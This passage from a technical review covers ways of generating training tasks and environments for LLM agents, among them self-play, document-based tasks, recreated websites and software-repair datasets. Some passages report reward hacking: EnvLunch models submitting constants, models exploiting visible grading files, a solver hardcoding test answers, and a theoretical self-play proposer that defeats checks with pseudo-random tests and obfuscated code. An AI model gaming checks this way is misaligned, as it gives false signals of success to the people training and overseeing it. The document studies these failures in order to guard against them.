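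Self-play before training on human-written tasks also gave better results than training on those tasks alone, by 2.9 points on ALFWorld, 13.6 on ScienceWorld and 6.6 on AppWorld. Some of this gain may come from longer training, because the combined runs had 200 steps of self-play before their 150 steps on human-written tasks.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method. (The ALFWorld scores here are for familiar room layouts, so they differ slightly from those above.)

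| Version | ALFWorld, 4B | ScienceWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes tasks without acting; a vote sets the answer | 59.29 | 4.80 | 29.46 |
| Proposer acts first; solver gets no partial credit | 65.71 | 24.70 | 45.83 |
| Full method with checkpoints | 84.29 | 42.92 | 59.67 |

Checkpoints added 14 to 19 points. On AppWorld, the benefit was concentrated in the most complex tasks, where complete successes are rare.

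### Why Self-Challenging does worse

Self-Challenging's proposer writes an instruction, a verifier in Python, an example solution and three failure cases. The software keeps a task only if the verifier accepts the solution and rejects all three failure cases. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote tasks for a simulated shop, 5.2% passed. Without the failure cases, 9.5% passed, but many of their verifiers were too lenient, and some accepted a solver that had done nothing.

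One of the researchers read 50 rollouts for each version of the filter. With the full filter there were no false positives in the sample, but in many rollouts the solver failed because the task was faulty. Usually the instruction omitted a detail, such as which order to return. Explorer-Zero's unmentioned Inbox is the same kind of problem, so recording states doesn't prevent it. Even with these faults, Self-Challenging raised the average success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 12.0% to 23.5% across four environments.

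Verifiers written by newer models are still unreliable. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write verifiers and tested the verifiers on solutions that the models hadn't seen. On tasks that depend on an environment's state, including some from AppWorld, the verifiers accepted an average of only 27.7% of valid solutions. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless lookup. Requiring an example solution to pass would catch some of these verifiers, but not those whose example is based on the same mistaken assumption, and Yin and colleagues found such cases.

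Without checkpoints, Explorer-Zero scored 24.70 on ScienceWorld and 45.83 on AppWorld, below Self-Challenging's 35.69 and 51.93. This ablation doesn't support the conclusion that Explorer-Zero wins because it records states instead of writing verifiers. Its lead on those two benchmarks seems to depend on partial credit or on the more structured tasks that the checkpoint bonus encourages, but the ablation removes both at once and so doesn't separate their effects. Giving Self-Challenging partial credit as well would compare the two kinds of verifier more fairly.

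### Goals without instructions

*EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rules out a mismatch between the instruction and the verifier by giving the agent no instruction. It applies a random series of valid operations to a database and shows the agent only the database and the final result. The agent has to find a query that produces this result.

Suppose the operations select a shop's completed orders, worth 50, 40 and 30, and add them up. The agent sees the total, 120, and could cheat by submitting a program that just prints 120. To catch this, EnvLunch also runs the submission on altered copies of the database that the agent never sees. In a copy without the order worth 40, the original operations give 80, so the program that prints 120 fails.

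When trained without these copies, the model learned to submit constants and stopped querying the database. Its accuracy on 208 held-out tasks of this kind fell from 28.1% before training to 16.8%. Training with the copies raised it to 46.1%.

EnvLunch is a warm-up before training on human-labelled tasks. Across six data-analysis benchmarks and a range of training-set sizes, it raised average accuracy by 9.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 9.3 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. Warming up on Self-Challenging-style tasks made from the same databases raised accuracy by 5.2 and 1.6 points, respectively. So a goal can be useful for training even if no user would ask for it.

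The benefits extend beyond databases, though less reliably. On ALFWorld, the smaller model gained 2.1 points and the larger one 3.7. On AppWorld, they gained 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively, but the test had only 57 tasks.

### Changing an environment to suit the agent

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original tasks and verifiers and changes the conditions around them. Its example is the ALFWorld task of putting a clean mug on a desk. A component called a Stage takes actions before the agent starts, such as hiding the mug in a drawer. A Contract changes what the agent can see or do, for example by cutting the room's description to two sentences. A Chain adds another task, such as heating a potato, and requires both original verifiers to accept the result.

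A model called EnvRigger chooses the changes. It examines five attempts by the agent, identifies a weakness, writes a Stage or a Contract that targets it, and tests the altered task with five new attempts. It can revise the change up to five times. In an experiment on 100 ALFWorld tasks, the target was a solve rate between 0.4 and 0.6, and EnvRigger raised the share of tasks in that range from 6% to 80%.

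The largest gain in the main results, 9.0 points, is on unfamiliar ALFWorld layouts, where success rose from 61.4% to 70.4%. In this experiment, the researchers extracted written advice from the model's attempts in the original or altered environments and gave it that advice during the test, without changing its weights. When they used reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model instead, the altered environments raised success on familiar layouts from 81.4% to 87.9%, but success on unfamiliar ones fell from 89.6% to 88.8%. The 9.0-point gain is therefore weak evidence about what EnvHarness adds to weight training.

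*EnvHarness* also compares its advice with advice from newly generated environments or tasks:

| Benchmark | Generator | Generated | EnvHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar layouts | GenEnv, a model that simulates the household | 61.9 | 70.4 |
| WebArena, imitation websites | VeriEnv, which builds copies of websites | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-smith | 50.1 | 52.6 |

The differences on WebArena and SWE-bench are about as large as the standard deviations. In a longer test on SWE-bench Verified, with 300 environments from each source, EnvHarness reached 54.8%, compared with 52.1% for unaltered environments and 50.4% for SWE-smith. But EnvRigger designed each batch for the agent's current weaknesses, while the environments from the other two sources were not tailored this way. The results are therefore stronger evidence for targeting weaknesses than for a general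 advantage of human-built environments over generated ones.

An altered task may not teach anything useful even if its human-written verifier is still sound, because a model chose which obstacle the agent should practise on. One Contract made a standard testing command report that it didn't exist, and the agent learned a workaround that helps only when the command is broken.

### More tasks are not more environments

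All these methods produce more tasks per environment, which can help a lot. In one of Self-Challenging's environments, Zhou and colleagues found that more rollouts on the same 200 tasks improved training scores but slightly lowered test scores. With 800 tasks, test scores also rose steadily.

However, the agent mostly learned things specific to each environment, such as asking a shop's customers for their email address and zip code before looking up an account. Training one model on all four environments together gave an average of 23.0%, no better than the 23.5% from training a separate model for each. EnvLunch's results on ALFWorld and AppWorld show that some general habits do carry over, such as inspecting data before acting on it, but the agent still needs to know a particular shop's rules.

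The supply of useful tasks in an environment can also shrink. By EnvRigger's third round on SWE-bench, the agent solved about a third of the training tasks on every attempt, and every change EnvRigger tried on them either made no difference or made them impossible. Explorer-Zero's proposer used less of AppWorld as training went on. The share of its tasks that involved more than one app fell from 27% to 18%, even though the prompt described two-app tasks as the most valuable and each extra app earned a bonus.

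A proposer in AppWorld can combine Amazon and Todoist in many ways, but it can't create a tax-return task if there is no tax software, or a task that teaches a refund rule missing from the shop's code. EnvHarness can add obstacles and join tasks together, but it adds no new application. Explorer-Zero and EnvHarness also need an environment that can be reset to a known starting state, which excludes most live websites and real user accounts. A thousand new AppWorld tasks may replace a lot of human task-writing, but they all use the same environment, and people still have to build any new one.

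## SPICE and related systems: tasks drawn from documents, tool manuals and real websites

A generator that works only from its own knowledge can't write a task about a fact or an application it has never encountered. To fill some of these gaps, several systems give the generator outside material, such as web pages, software manuals or screenshots of real websites.

### Hiding the document from the solver

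*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, brought documents into self-play. A model acting as the proposer reads a passage from the web and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. The same model then acts as the solver and sees only the question.

One passage gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the Earth's distance from the Sun (149,600,000 km). Early in training, the proposer wrote a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. By step 480, it was writing one about an alien moon, also 3,475 km wide, that orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. The solver had to calculate the star's distance. Two objects look the same size when their diameters are in the same ratio as their distances, so the answer is 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475, or about 149.7 million km. The closest of the four options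 was 149.6 million km, the passage's figure for the Earth's distance from the Sun.

In SPICE, only the proposer sees the passage, so it can look up an answer that the solver has to remember or derive. If the solver saw the passage too, it could copy many of the answers. The passage supplies both new facts and an answer key. If the proposer didn't have it, SPICE would need a majority vote among the solver's attempts, as in R-Zero.

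This check is weaker than Absolute Zero's Python interpreter. SPICE accepts any correctly formatted question without independently confirming that the answer follows from it. If the proposer had put the alien moon at 384,000 km, the right answer would have been about 153.7 million km, but the figure in the passage would still be 149.6 million. If the question had no multiple-choice options, a solver that calculated correctly would get no reward.

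If v is the variance of the solver's results, p(1−p), the proposer's reward is

exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02).

This reward is 1 at a solve rate of one half, 0.82 at a quarter or three quarters, and 0.04 when the solver always or never succeeds. A badly formatted question gets −0.1. Like Absolute Zero's reward, it can be high even when the solver is only guessing. If the solver makes eight random guesses among four options, the proposer receives about 0.68 on average.

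### How much the documents add

Liu and colleagues trained four small models on 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical. They also ran the comparison methods themselves. The scores below are averages over eleven mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. The "fixed proposer" is a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that also reads the documents but isn't trained.

| Starting model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed proposer | SPICE |
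|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE comes first in every row, but the exact margins may be unreliable. For OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score is identical to the best rival's on seven of the eleven benchmarks, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

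Qwen3-4B scored 35.8 before training, 40.7 after self-play without documents, and 43.9 after the full SPICE training with documents. Most of the 8.1-point gain (4.9 points) therefore came from self-play without documents, and the documents added the other 3.2.

The gains also depended on what the documents were about, and were largest in the subjects they covered. Training on mathematical documents alone raised the mathematics average from 40.3 to 53.4 but the general reasoning average only from 27.9 to 29.8. Training on general documents alone raised the general reasoning average to 37.0 and the mathematics average to 44.4.

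Liu and colleagues also compared rewards for the proposer. Their own reward scored 44.9, R-Zero's scored 43.6, and a rule that rewards any question with mixed results scored 41.4. They list 40.7 for Absolute Zero's reward, but the scores in that row are the same as the complete Absolute Zero method's on all eleven benchmarks, so the row probably doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Turning a manual into practice

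Software documentation can supply tasks as well as facts. *Learn-by-interact* (Su, Sun and colleagues, January 2025) used help pages this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each page and drafted three instructions that a user might give. An agent then tried to carry them out in the software, and a model rewrote the instructions to match what the agent had done.

In one example, an agent was told to load a file from Google Drive into BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. On its fourth action, it chose Google Cloud Storage as the source instead and continued from there. Its actions were a good demonstration of how to link a file in Google Cloud Storage to BigQuery, though not of the original task, so that became the new instruction.

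The model also writes instructions for parts of an attempt. The agent's first action opened a dataset named "demo", so the model wrote a question about when the dataset was created. An attempt with n actions contains n(n+1)/2 sequences of one or more consecutive actions, so the 13 actions in this example could provide up to 91 demonstrations. Two models review each demonstration, and the software keeps it only if both approve.

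This produces worked examples rather than tasks with verifiers. A model can be trained to imitate them or given a few in its prompt. Training on them raised Codestral-22B's success rate on WebArena's imitation websites from 4.7% to 24.2%, while training with the original instructions raised it to only 10.2%. Rewriting also produces many more examples from each attempt, so this 14-point difference isn't due only to correcting mismatches.

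Another comparison shows what the manuals contributed. These are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on WebArena with different material in its prompt:

| Material in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Help pages | 36.9% |
| Examples from tasks invented by looking at the websites | 39.6% |
| Examples from tasks based on help pages | 48.0% |

The agent gained very little from reading the help pages. They were much more useful for choosing what it should practise, probably because people write them about things users often want to do.

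Some of the benefit carried over to sites that were not in the training data. When Su and colleagues left out all examples from WebArena's content management site, training still raised Codestral's score on that site from 3.3% to 12.6%. Training on an equally large set that included examples from the site raised it to 17.6%.

Rewriting guarantees that an instruction fits what the agent did, but not that the agent ever does what the manual describes. If the agent never finds the Google Drive option, the training data will contain no example of using it, even if the manual explains it clearly.

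### Agent-World: gathering databases and tools

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also describes some tasks only after carrying them out, but it builds the environments as well. It starts with about 2,000 themes taken from product requirement documents, descriptions of existing tools, and listings of servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to software. For each theme, an agent searches the web for data and arranges it into a database, which the agent then expands over several rounds. A coding agent writes tools for reading or changing the database, along with tests for those tools. The finished collection has 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools.

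To make a task, a language model first rates how strongly the tools in an environment depend on each other. The link between two tools gets a weight of 3 if one needs the other's output, such as a booking number, 2 if the dependency is optional, and 1 if the tools are unrelated. The software then takes a random walk from tool to tool that favours higher weights. If the probabilities are proportional to the weights, it chooses between three possible next tools with weights of 3, 2 and 1 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

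The software runs the resulting sequence and records what each tool returns. A model then writes the final request, without naming the tools, and also writes the answer and a grading rubric. During training, a language model applies the rubric, and an attempt earns a reward only if it meets every criterion.

A second kind of task allows for loops and conditions. The model writes a request, a Python program that solves it, and another program that checks the answer or the final state of the database. For both kinds, an agent makes five attempts, and the task is kept if at least two agree on an answer or pass the check. As with R-Zero's votes, the attempts can agree on a wrong answer.

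Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong model, solved most of the surviving tasks only once in ten attempts. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are hard, but false negatives could also explain part of the low solve rate.

Training began with imitating 40,000 attempts by Doubao-Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model, and continued with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. The table compares the results with those of *Agent World Model* (2026), whose 1,000 environments are entirely synthetic. MCP-Mark tests agents on tools such as GitHub, Notion and the Postgres database, BFCL V4 tests function calling, and τ²-Bench tests customer service.

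| Model | Environments | MCP-Mark | BFCL V4 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 2.4 | 40.4 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent World Model | 2.4 | 40.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent-World | 8.9 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 3.4 | 41.0 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Agent World Model | 5.1 | 42.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Agent-World | 13.3 | 55.8 | 60.9 |

The last column is the plain average of τ²-Bench's retail, telecom and airline scores. Dong and colleagues report higher averages for Agent-World, 61.8 and 65.4, which appear to leave out its airline results.

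These gains on human-built benchmarks are large but uneven. Most of the 14-billion-parameter model's improvement on MCP-Mark came from Postgres, where its score rose from 9.5% to 38.1%. On GitHub it stayed at 4.4%. Training transferred best to work with databases like Agent-World's own. Both models' scores fell by seven or eight points on BFCL's simpler single-turn function calls.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of real data, because Agent-World differs from *Agent World Model* in its tasks, its rewards and its 40,000 demonstrations from another model, as well as in its data source. A better test would be to build the same environments twice, once with gathered data and once with invented data, and train on both in the same way.

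Dong and colleagues did vary the number of environments. The smaller model's average on four tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978, and the gains shrank after the first 500. Half of the rise in the average came from the web search test, where the model's score went from 7% to 47%. More environments may also have meant more training data, so variety isn't the only possible explanation.

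In a separate experiment, a model diagnosed the agent's failures and generated new tasks aimed at them. Two rounds of this raised the 14-billion-parameter model's Postgres score from 29.5% to 38.1% and its BFCL score from 52.4% to 55.8%. The experiment had no control with the same amount of extra training on untargeted tasks, so it isn't clear how much the diagnosis helped.

### Recreating websites from screenshots

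*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, a system that copies whole websites. A coding agent running GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real website and writes a working imitation, including its database. The agent then uses the imitation through a browser and fixes the bugs it finds. Building a site and generating its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average.

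The coding agent also writes a programming interface that reads the database directly and is available to the verifiers but not to the agent in training. In one task, the agent in training has to sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the cheapest one. A short validation program runs the same search through the interface and gets the name "Reed-Hill Apartments" and a price. This shows that the task has an answer and supplies it to the verifier.

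VeriEnv produced 7,400 tasks on 149 sites, and Chae and colleagues used 97 of the sites for training. They had small models attempt the tasks, kept the attempts that the verifiers accepted, and trained the models to imitate those attempts. None of the training sites appeared in the tests.

| Model | WebArena-Lite, before | WebArena-Lite, after | Mind2Web-Online, before | Mind2Web-Online, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
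| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 24.6% |

Mind2Web-Online uses live websites, so some of what the models learned on the copies transferred to real sites. The gains are still modest in absolute terms. Qwen3-4B solved 23 of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite instead of 13, and its success rate on the hardest Mind2Web-Online tasks fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Scores generally rose as the number of training sites increased.

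Four graduate students checked a small sample of the sites and tasks. They judged 90% of the tasks possible but only 76% of the verifiers correct. The most common fault occurred when a reset filled the database with different random data. For example, the cheapest apartment might then have a new name while the verifier still checked for the old one. Running the validation program again fixes this.

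Internal checks wouldn't reveal a misunderstanding of the original site. Suppose the real site includes fees when it sorts apartments by price, but the copy doesn't. The validation program would accept the copy's order because it uses the same database and search code. The task would pass every check and still teach the agent something false about the real site. Screenshots make such mistakes likely, since they show what a page looks like but not the rules behind it.

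### What the material leaves out

The case for real material rests mainly on two direct comparisons. Documents added 3.2 points in SPICE, and help pages added 8.4 points in Learn-by-interact. Both results suggest that outside sources fill gaps in what a generator would propose on its own. But public sources can't fill all of these gaps, because they leave out much of what a worker needs to know.

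The most obvious thing missing from documents is unwritten practice. A shop's manual may explain how to issue a refund but leave out that staff always phone the warehouse first. Sometimes there is no manual. Su and colleagues had none for the shop in WebArena, so they used Amazon's help pages. Those pages are a reasonable guide to what shoppers want, such as tracking a delivery, but not to another shop's rules.

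Exceptions are easy to lose even when they appear in the source. Agent-World's hotel environment lists a cancellation policy for each room, but none of its six tools can cancel a booking. An agent trained there could learn to quote the policy but not to apply it when a guest cancels late.

Permissions and consequences are often missing too. Agent-World's calendar tools return any employee's meetings to whoever asks, so an agent has no reason to learn that some calendars are private. Its email environment holds 2,000 invented messages but can't send any, unlike the email server it imitates. VeriEnv's interface deliberately excludes payments, authentication and personal data, which is a sensible safety precaution but prevents the verifiers from checking whether an agent paid the right person. In their survey, Yang and colleagues say that generated environments need to preserve the consequences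 that actions have in the real setting, which these examples don't fully do.

The generator can also misread good material. Agent-World keeps a tool if it passes more than half of its tests, so one that fails four out of ten can stay. The same agent wrote the tool and its tests, so one misunderstanding could affect both, as in General Agent. Gathering more documents wouldn't correct such an error, but a person who knows the service might notice it, and so might a program that compares the tool's output with the real service's.

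Many of the missing rules are written down in a service's source code, access settings and records of past work, but not on its public pages. Hotels and banks rarely publish this material. Open-source software is an exception because its code and tests are public.

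## SWE-smith: software repair tasks made from existing code

Open-source projects already contain much of what a repair task needs. They have working code, and their developers have usually written many small tests to check that it still works. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used these tests as verifiers in *SWE-smith*. They put bugs into Python projects, kept the bugs that made at least one existing test fail, and trained a model to repair them.

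### One bug, from injection to graded task

Each project first needs a working installation. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet installs the project and runs its tests, and a person checks the result. Yang and colleagues save each installation as a container image, a packaged copy that other machines can start. All the tasks from a project share one image, so adding tasks requires no further installation work. The whole dataset, which covers 128 projects, took about 20 hours of human work.

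SWE-smith prompts a model to rewrite a function so that it contains a subtle logical error. The prompt includes suggested errors, such as changing (a + b) × c to a + (b × c). If a shop's code calculates the cost of an order as (price + delivery) × quantity, the model might change the formula to price + (delivery × quantity).

The shop has two tests of this function, both with a price of 10 and a delivery charge of 2. The first orders one item and expects 12. It still passes, because the altered function returns 10 + (2 × 1) = 12. The second orders three items and expects 36, but it now fails because the function returns 10 + (2 × 3) = 16. SWE-smith keeps the bug and records that a fix must make the second test pass again and keep the first one passing. If the shop had only the first test, SWE-smith would have discarded the bug, even though the function would still return the wrong total for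 orders of more than one item.

A language model then receives the change, a failing test's code and the test output, and writes a bug report in the style of a GitHub issue. The solver receives this report and the damaged project. Both tests will pass whether it restores the original formula or writes price × quantity + delivery × quantity.

Such a task passes the no-op and reference-solution checks almost automatically, because the bug broke a test that the original code passed. The main exception involves flaky tests, which sometimes fail on correct code. If one fails just after a harmless change, the change looks like a bug.

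### Five ways to make a bug

Yang and colleagues used five methods to make 50,137 tasks. They compared four of the methods by training a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 507 successful repairs for each kind of task and testing it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

| Method | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts an error into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 5.7% |
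| A model rewrites a function from its description, without being asked for a bug | 35.0% | 4,173 | 8.8% |
| A program makes a random edit, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a change that developers made in the past | 33.8% | 2,344 | 9.2% |
| A program combines several of the bugs above | 96.9% | 10,092 | not tested |

The top three scores are too close to rank, with margins of about 1.5 to 1.8 points. Deliberate errors did clearly worse, even though they made up over a third of the dataset. Accidental mistakes in a rewritten function may resemble real bugs more closely. They change a median of 24 lines of code, compared with 3 for a deliberate error.

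Generated bug reports worked about as well as the original ones. Training on past changes gave a score of 7.8% with the developers' own reports and 7.7% with generated reports. When the report was just a failing test, the score was 7.3%. The trained model then tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 379 after training on generated reports, because the tests in its training examples already reproduced the bugs.

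For their main result, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%, which was then the best for an open model. Claude scored 58.2%. Because the model was trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, the gain depends on Claude's demonstrations as well as on the tasks. In a fairer test of the tasks, with 500 successful attempts, SWE-smith roughly matched R2E-Gym, a dataset made from real changes. With the number of attempts fixed at 700, scores rose roughly logarithmically as the number of projects increased from 4 to 100.

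### Mining changes that people already made

Developers on GitHub propose changes in pull requests, which a project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Many pull requests resolve an issue (a bug report or feature request), and some also add tests. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) turned such pull requests into tasks.

They separate the new tests from the rest of the change, add only the tests to the old code and run the full test suite. Then they add the rest of the change and run the suite again. The tests that fail the first time and pass the second show whether a solver has fixed the problem. The issue serves as the instruction and the developers' change as the reference solution, so people wrote every part of the task except the installation scripts.

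Very few pull requests qualify:

| Requirement | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also resolves an issue | 805,598 |
| Comes from a suitable project | 583,809 |
| Project installs, and a test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 |
| Three language models all judge the issue clear enough | 32,079 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Some of this loss is avoidable, because an agent had only one attempt at installing each project and succeeded for about 20% of them. In a separate test on 103 projects, the best agent's success rate rose from 27% with one attempt to 63% with ten. The tasks cover 20 languages and more than 3,600 projects. The later conference version of *SWE-rebench V2* has over 36,000 tasks.

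*R2E-Gym* (2025) also starts from real code changes, but language models write the problem descriptions and any missing tests, so a change can become a task even if nobody filed an issue. Its curated subset has 4,578 tasks from ten Python projects.

Mining's one clear advantage over SWE-smith is that each task comes from a problem somebody really had. But mining yields at most one task from each code change, and the supply grows only as fast as people write software.

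### Self-play SWE-RL: one model breaks and repairs

SWE-smith's bugs also do not change as the solver improves. In a project led by Meta, Wei, Sun and colleagues trained a single model to both insert and repair bugs (*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, 2025). The model starts with installed projects but no instructions for running their tests.

The proposer explores a project, chooses some of its test files and works out how to run them. It then damages the code and deletes or weakens tests so that the remaining ones no longer reveal the bug. The solver gets no bug report. It sees the damaged project, without its version history, and a list of the test changes in reverse, which shows what the code should do. Before grading, the software restores the original test files, so a solver gains nothing by editing them.

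A program first checks that the bug makes enough tests fail and that weakening the tests hides at least some of the failures. It then restores each damaged file in turn, leaving the others broken. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the damage to that file wasn't needed for the bug, and the program rejects the proposal.

The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If s is its solve rate over eight attempts, the proposer earns:

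- −1 if the proposal fails the checks
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

This reward adapts Absolute Zero's but gives the proposer less for easy tasks. At a solve rate of one half, the proposer earns 0.1 instead of 0.5, and above about 0.56 its reward is negative.

The proposer still shouldn't aim for the hardest possible bug, because eight attempts may all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the proposer's average reward is

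1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

The last term is the penalty for cases in which no attempt succeeds. The average reward is −0.57 for a bug with p = 0.02, 0.37 for one with p = 0.25, and 0.09 for one with p = 0.5. It peaks at about p = 0.26, close to the value of around 0.2 that Wei and colleagues give.

Self-play training started from a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. It raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Self-play also consistently scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same projects with human-written or human-curated issues and tests. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the solver never saw during self-play, so the gains are good evidence of transfer. They don't show how much of the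 improvement came from the quality of the generated bugs and how much from a fresh supply of them. Training only on repairs, with bugs saved from earlier self-play, gave worse results than full self-play.

When Wei and colleagues simply asked the proposer for bugs, it often made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and training on these worked worst. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing that with reversals of past changes worked best. This pattern fits SWE-smith's poor results with deliberate errors. Adding solve rate to the reward made almost no difference compared with rewarding any bug that passed the checks.

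Wei and colleagues also describe how a capable proposer could defeat the system. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, so the solve rate would be near ideal whatever the solver did. Requiring the same result on every run wouldn't prevent this, because the test could calculate its "random" result from the text of the solver's code. If the proposer couldn't change the tests, it could put the random failure in the program and scramble the code so that nobody could find it. These strategies are theoretical, but because of them Wei and colleagues recommend limited self-play, with tasks that stay close to real code.

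The method therefore needs less human labelling than mining, but it still relies on projects that people wrote, and the proposer has to choose from the test files already in them.

### Do the tasks still work?

A task that worked for its makers may fail on another company's machines a year later. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes testing several open datasets before reinforcement learning. The company ran the reference-solution and no-op checks on each task, using fresh containers and the full grading process. It retried failures up to ten times to distinguish flaky tests from broken ones.

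| Dataset | Tasks before | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 98.8% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 97.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85.2% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47.5% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 19.6% |

The general causes were broken container images, tests that needed a network connection, and expected outputs that no longer matched. Most of R2E-Gym's 56 rejected tasks came from two networking libraries, aiohttp and tornado, whose tests are sensitive to timing or the connection. In Multi-SWE, some tasks counted as solved before any change to the code.

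The datasets probably differ partly because they cover different ranges of software. R2E-Gym has ten projects in one language, so a few working installations support thousands of tasks. Multi-SWE covers seven languages and SWE-rebench V2 covers 20, and each language has its own tools for building programs and running tests. One fault in a shared setup can disable many tasks.

The low figure for SWE-rebench V2 doesn't mean that four fifths of its tasks are faulty, because Prime Intellect removed whole languages in which many images were broken and may have discarded working tasks as well. It also publishes a nearly complete copy, *SWE rebench V2*, which leaves out only three tasks whose images have disappeared. According to its notes, the images for another 68 tasks exist but fail to convert on Prime Intellect's platform, which is a problem with the platform rather than the tasks.

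The standards also differed. Tasks in SWE-rebench V2 had to pass two independent runs with the reference fix, while R2E-Gym's were allowed up to ten retries. A correct fix that passes a flaky test 90% of the time would pass two runs in a row 81% of the time, but would almost certainly pass at least once in ten. If one pass was enough for R2E-Gym, its 98.8% reflects a looser standard than the other figures do.

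Prime Intellect gives no such count for SWE-smith, which has since grown to more than 80,000 tasks in several languages. SWE-smith's tasks should do well on these checks because they share tested installations, but they can still have flaky tests and broken container images.

### Correct fixes that the tests reject

Neither check can detect tests that reject correct fixes. The developers wrote the tests to go with the reference fix, so it passes even if a different correct fix would fail.

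A task from *SWE rebench V2* illustrates the problem. A user of copy-webpack-plugin, a tool that copies files while building a website, asked for an option called "order" to control how it handles files with the same name from several places. The developers added the option but called it "priority", and their tests use that name. A solver that built a working "order" option, as the issue requested, would fail. Some of the required tests also compare error messages with stored text, so the wording of an error can also decide the reward.

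Badertdinov and colleagues found this kind of hidden naming requirement when they examined attempts by seven models. To fix it, they supply a note listing the names the tests expect, which for this task mentions "priority". The note makes the task fair, but it also leaves the solver with less of the design to decide.

Prime Intellect says tests can also wrongly require specific private helper functions or an exact form for a returned value. Epoch AI warns of a related problem on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model may reorganize code sensibly and update the tests to match, but the benchmark grades it with the original tests, which may no longer fit the code.

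This is less of a problem with injected bugs. The rest of the project already uses the function names, so a solver can usually see what to call things. The solver may still have to guess the exact wording of an error message that the bug removed.

Showing the solver the tests, as self-play SWE-RL does, would settle most of these questions. But the solver can then pass those tests without fixing the general problem. In the shop example, it could return 36 whenever the quantity is 3. Hidden tests make this harder, although wrong fixes can still pass them. Prime Intellect hides grading files until scoring because it has seen models exploit visible ones during training. The original R2E-Gym images and the original SWE-smith pipeline both left the tests readable.

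Finding wrongly rejected fixes requires reviewing the attempts that failed the tests. A person or a language model could do this, and Prime Intellect has roughly the latter in mind for a project it calls Agentic Judging. There is some evidence that tests and model assessments complement each other. *R2E-Gym* used both to choose the best of several attempts at a repair. Each method alone levelled off at about 42 to 43% on SWE-bench Verified, while combining them reached 51%. That result concerns choosing between attempts, though, and a model that can overrule failed tests during training gives the solver something new to exploit.

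### Which software work becomes a task

SWE-smith makes tasks from parts of a project that mining rarely covers. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Flask, a framework for building websites. SWE-bench mined 11 tasks from it, which together broke 15 of 207 tests, or 7%. SWE-smith made 267 tasks, which broke 422 of 474 tests, or 89%. Some of this difference comes from having 24 times as many tasks. But developers also add most tests alongside code that already works, and they seldom merge a change that breaks them, so a project's history contains few failures of those tests.

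Breaking more tests doesn't make the bugs realistic, and *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), a paper from Meta, notes that SWE-smith doesn't guarantee realism. A typical SWE-smith task changes five lines, while the median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines across three files. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by basing new bugs on real past fixes.

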